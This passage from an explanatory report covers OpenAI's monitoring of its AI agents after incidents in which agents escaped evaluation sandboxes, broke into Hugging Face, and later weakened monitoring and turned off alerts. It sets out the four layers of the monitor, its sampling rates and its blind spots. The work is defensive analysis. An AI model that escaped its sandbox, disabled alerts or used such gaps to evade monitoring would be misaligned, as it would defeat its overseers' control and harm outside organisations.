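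OpenAI also had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that they were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside monitoring coverage, according to the trade publication IT Brief Australia. The evaluations weren't part of that traffic, so the figure would have misled anyone who took it to cover all of OpenAI's agents. IT Brief UK adds that OpenAI couldn't yet confidently measure how often the monitors missed misbehaviour in real traffic.

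The evaluations also ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. In one of these safeguards, another model reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later tested this safeguard on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case tested. A good safety record in public products was therefore little evidence that the same models would be safe in this environment.

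Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions recent cyber incidents at every major AI lab. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. OpenAI's agents had defeated controls that should have contained them, whereas Anthropic's incidents resulted from the misconfiguration. An evaluation with the wrong network settings can still run and produce a score, so months of completed tests are no evidence that the settings are right. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test begins is a safer check.

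### Four layers of review

OpenAI announced new monitoring on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave more detail on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), but said the incident had shown how urgent the work was. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe the monitoring system's four layers.

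| Layer | What it does | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal values | Monitored activity, except frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| 1. Reviewer model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Whatever the probes flag, a random 5% of what they don't, and everything that skips them |
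| 2. Investigating agent | Can read the agent's whole history and run code to examine the evidence | Whatever the reviewer flags |
| 3. Automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person | Cases from sensitive workloads |

A case that has to pass through all four layers reaches a person only if every layer passes it on, so the layers' detection rates multiply. If each layer passed on 95% of the real problems it received, about 81% would reach a person. False-alarm rates also multiply, so if each layer passed on 5% of the harmless cases it received, only about six in a million would reach a person. A later layer can discard a false alarm but can't recover a problem that an earlier one missed, so it makes sense that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many problems as possible and accepts many false alarms.

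The random 5% sample is a check on the probes, because OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A bad session that the probes miss has a one in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer this way, though an incident spread over hundreds of sessions would almost certainly have at least one sampled. The sample is therefore more useful for finding what the probes miss than for stopping a particular agent. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewer, so they don't depend on the sample.

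For those two kinds of work, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, and responders to the most serious alerts then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. If each stage took the full 30 minutes, 90 minutes could pass between an agent's action and a pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when agents were online for three days before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. But the last step of that extraction took about three minutes, so this kind of monitoring has to catch the preparations for such a step.

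OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. From August, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra used tools, because it had decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

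### Pausing unless the flag is false

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

On 27 June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders need a good reason to let it continue. This makes little difference when the evidence is clear, but in June the responders had confirmed some strange behaviour without knowing how serious it was. When responders are unsure in this way, the new rule favours a pause, so a slow investigation no longer gives the agents more time.

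If "conclusively" means 99% sure the flag is false, responders should pause whenever the chance of a real violation is above 1%. Under the cost rule, this threshold is right if missing a violation is 99 times as bad as pausing for nothing. That ratio seems reasonable for most evaluations and training runs. A pause leaves expensive computers idle and delays research, but people can usually resume the work later, whereas they can't undo a break-in at another company.

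The rule applies only to alerts the system rates as severe, so a serious problem with a low rating could still continue. OpenAI says it is drawing up escalation criteria that include unauthorised communication between agents, which would cover the message board. The rule also depends on people following it. If severe alerts became frequent and were nearly always false, alarm fatigue could lead responders to dismiss them. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

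### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

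The 30-minute figure depends on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first got online after the repair about 76 hours before they extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. The point 30 hours before the extraction fell late on 9 July, the day two agents broke out of their sandboxes. OpenAI therefore seems to have started counting nearly two days after agents had regained internet access. An alert at that point would still have given responders more than a day to prevent the breach.

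The replay was worth doing, because a monitor that missed a known attack would be inadequate. But the designers already knew what the agents had done and could build the system to detect it. Even if the incident had been picked at random from all possible attacks, one detection in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%. Replaying an attack also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, so a system that paged the security team every half hour, whatever the agents were doing, would have passed this test.

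Recorded agents can't react to being caught, whereas live ones might try another route after a pause or behave differently if they knew about the monitor. A replay also can't show what the responders would have done with the alert. Staff received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the evaluation continue. Diario TI also points out that the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation of it has been published.

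An incident in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. Nobody had planned the escape, so the designers couldn't have tailored the monitor to its details. The incident tested the people as well as the software, and it showed that the repairs since July had left another way out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxing and other safeguards, and in this case monitoring limited the damage when the sandbox failed.

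However, we know about the September escape because the monitor caught it, and we can't calculate a detection rate from detected incidents alone. OpenAI says it also uses simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people look for ways to defeat the system. It discusses the limits of monitoring and its other methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of tests by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found several new vulnerabilities, but they tested the system as it stood on 21 July, before the redesign. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring during coding tasks. The same agents had also turned off some of its alerts. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this, according to *Agents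 turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026).
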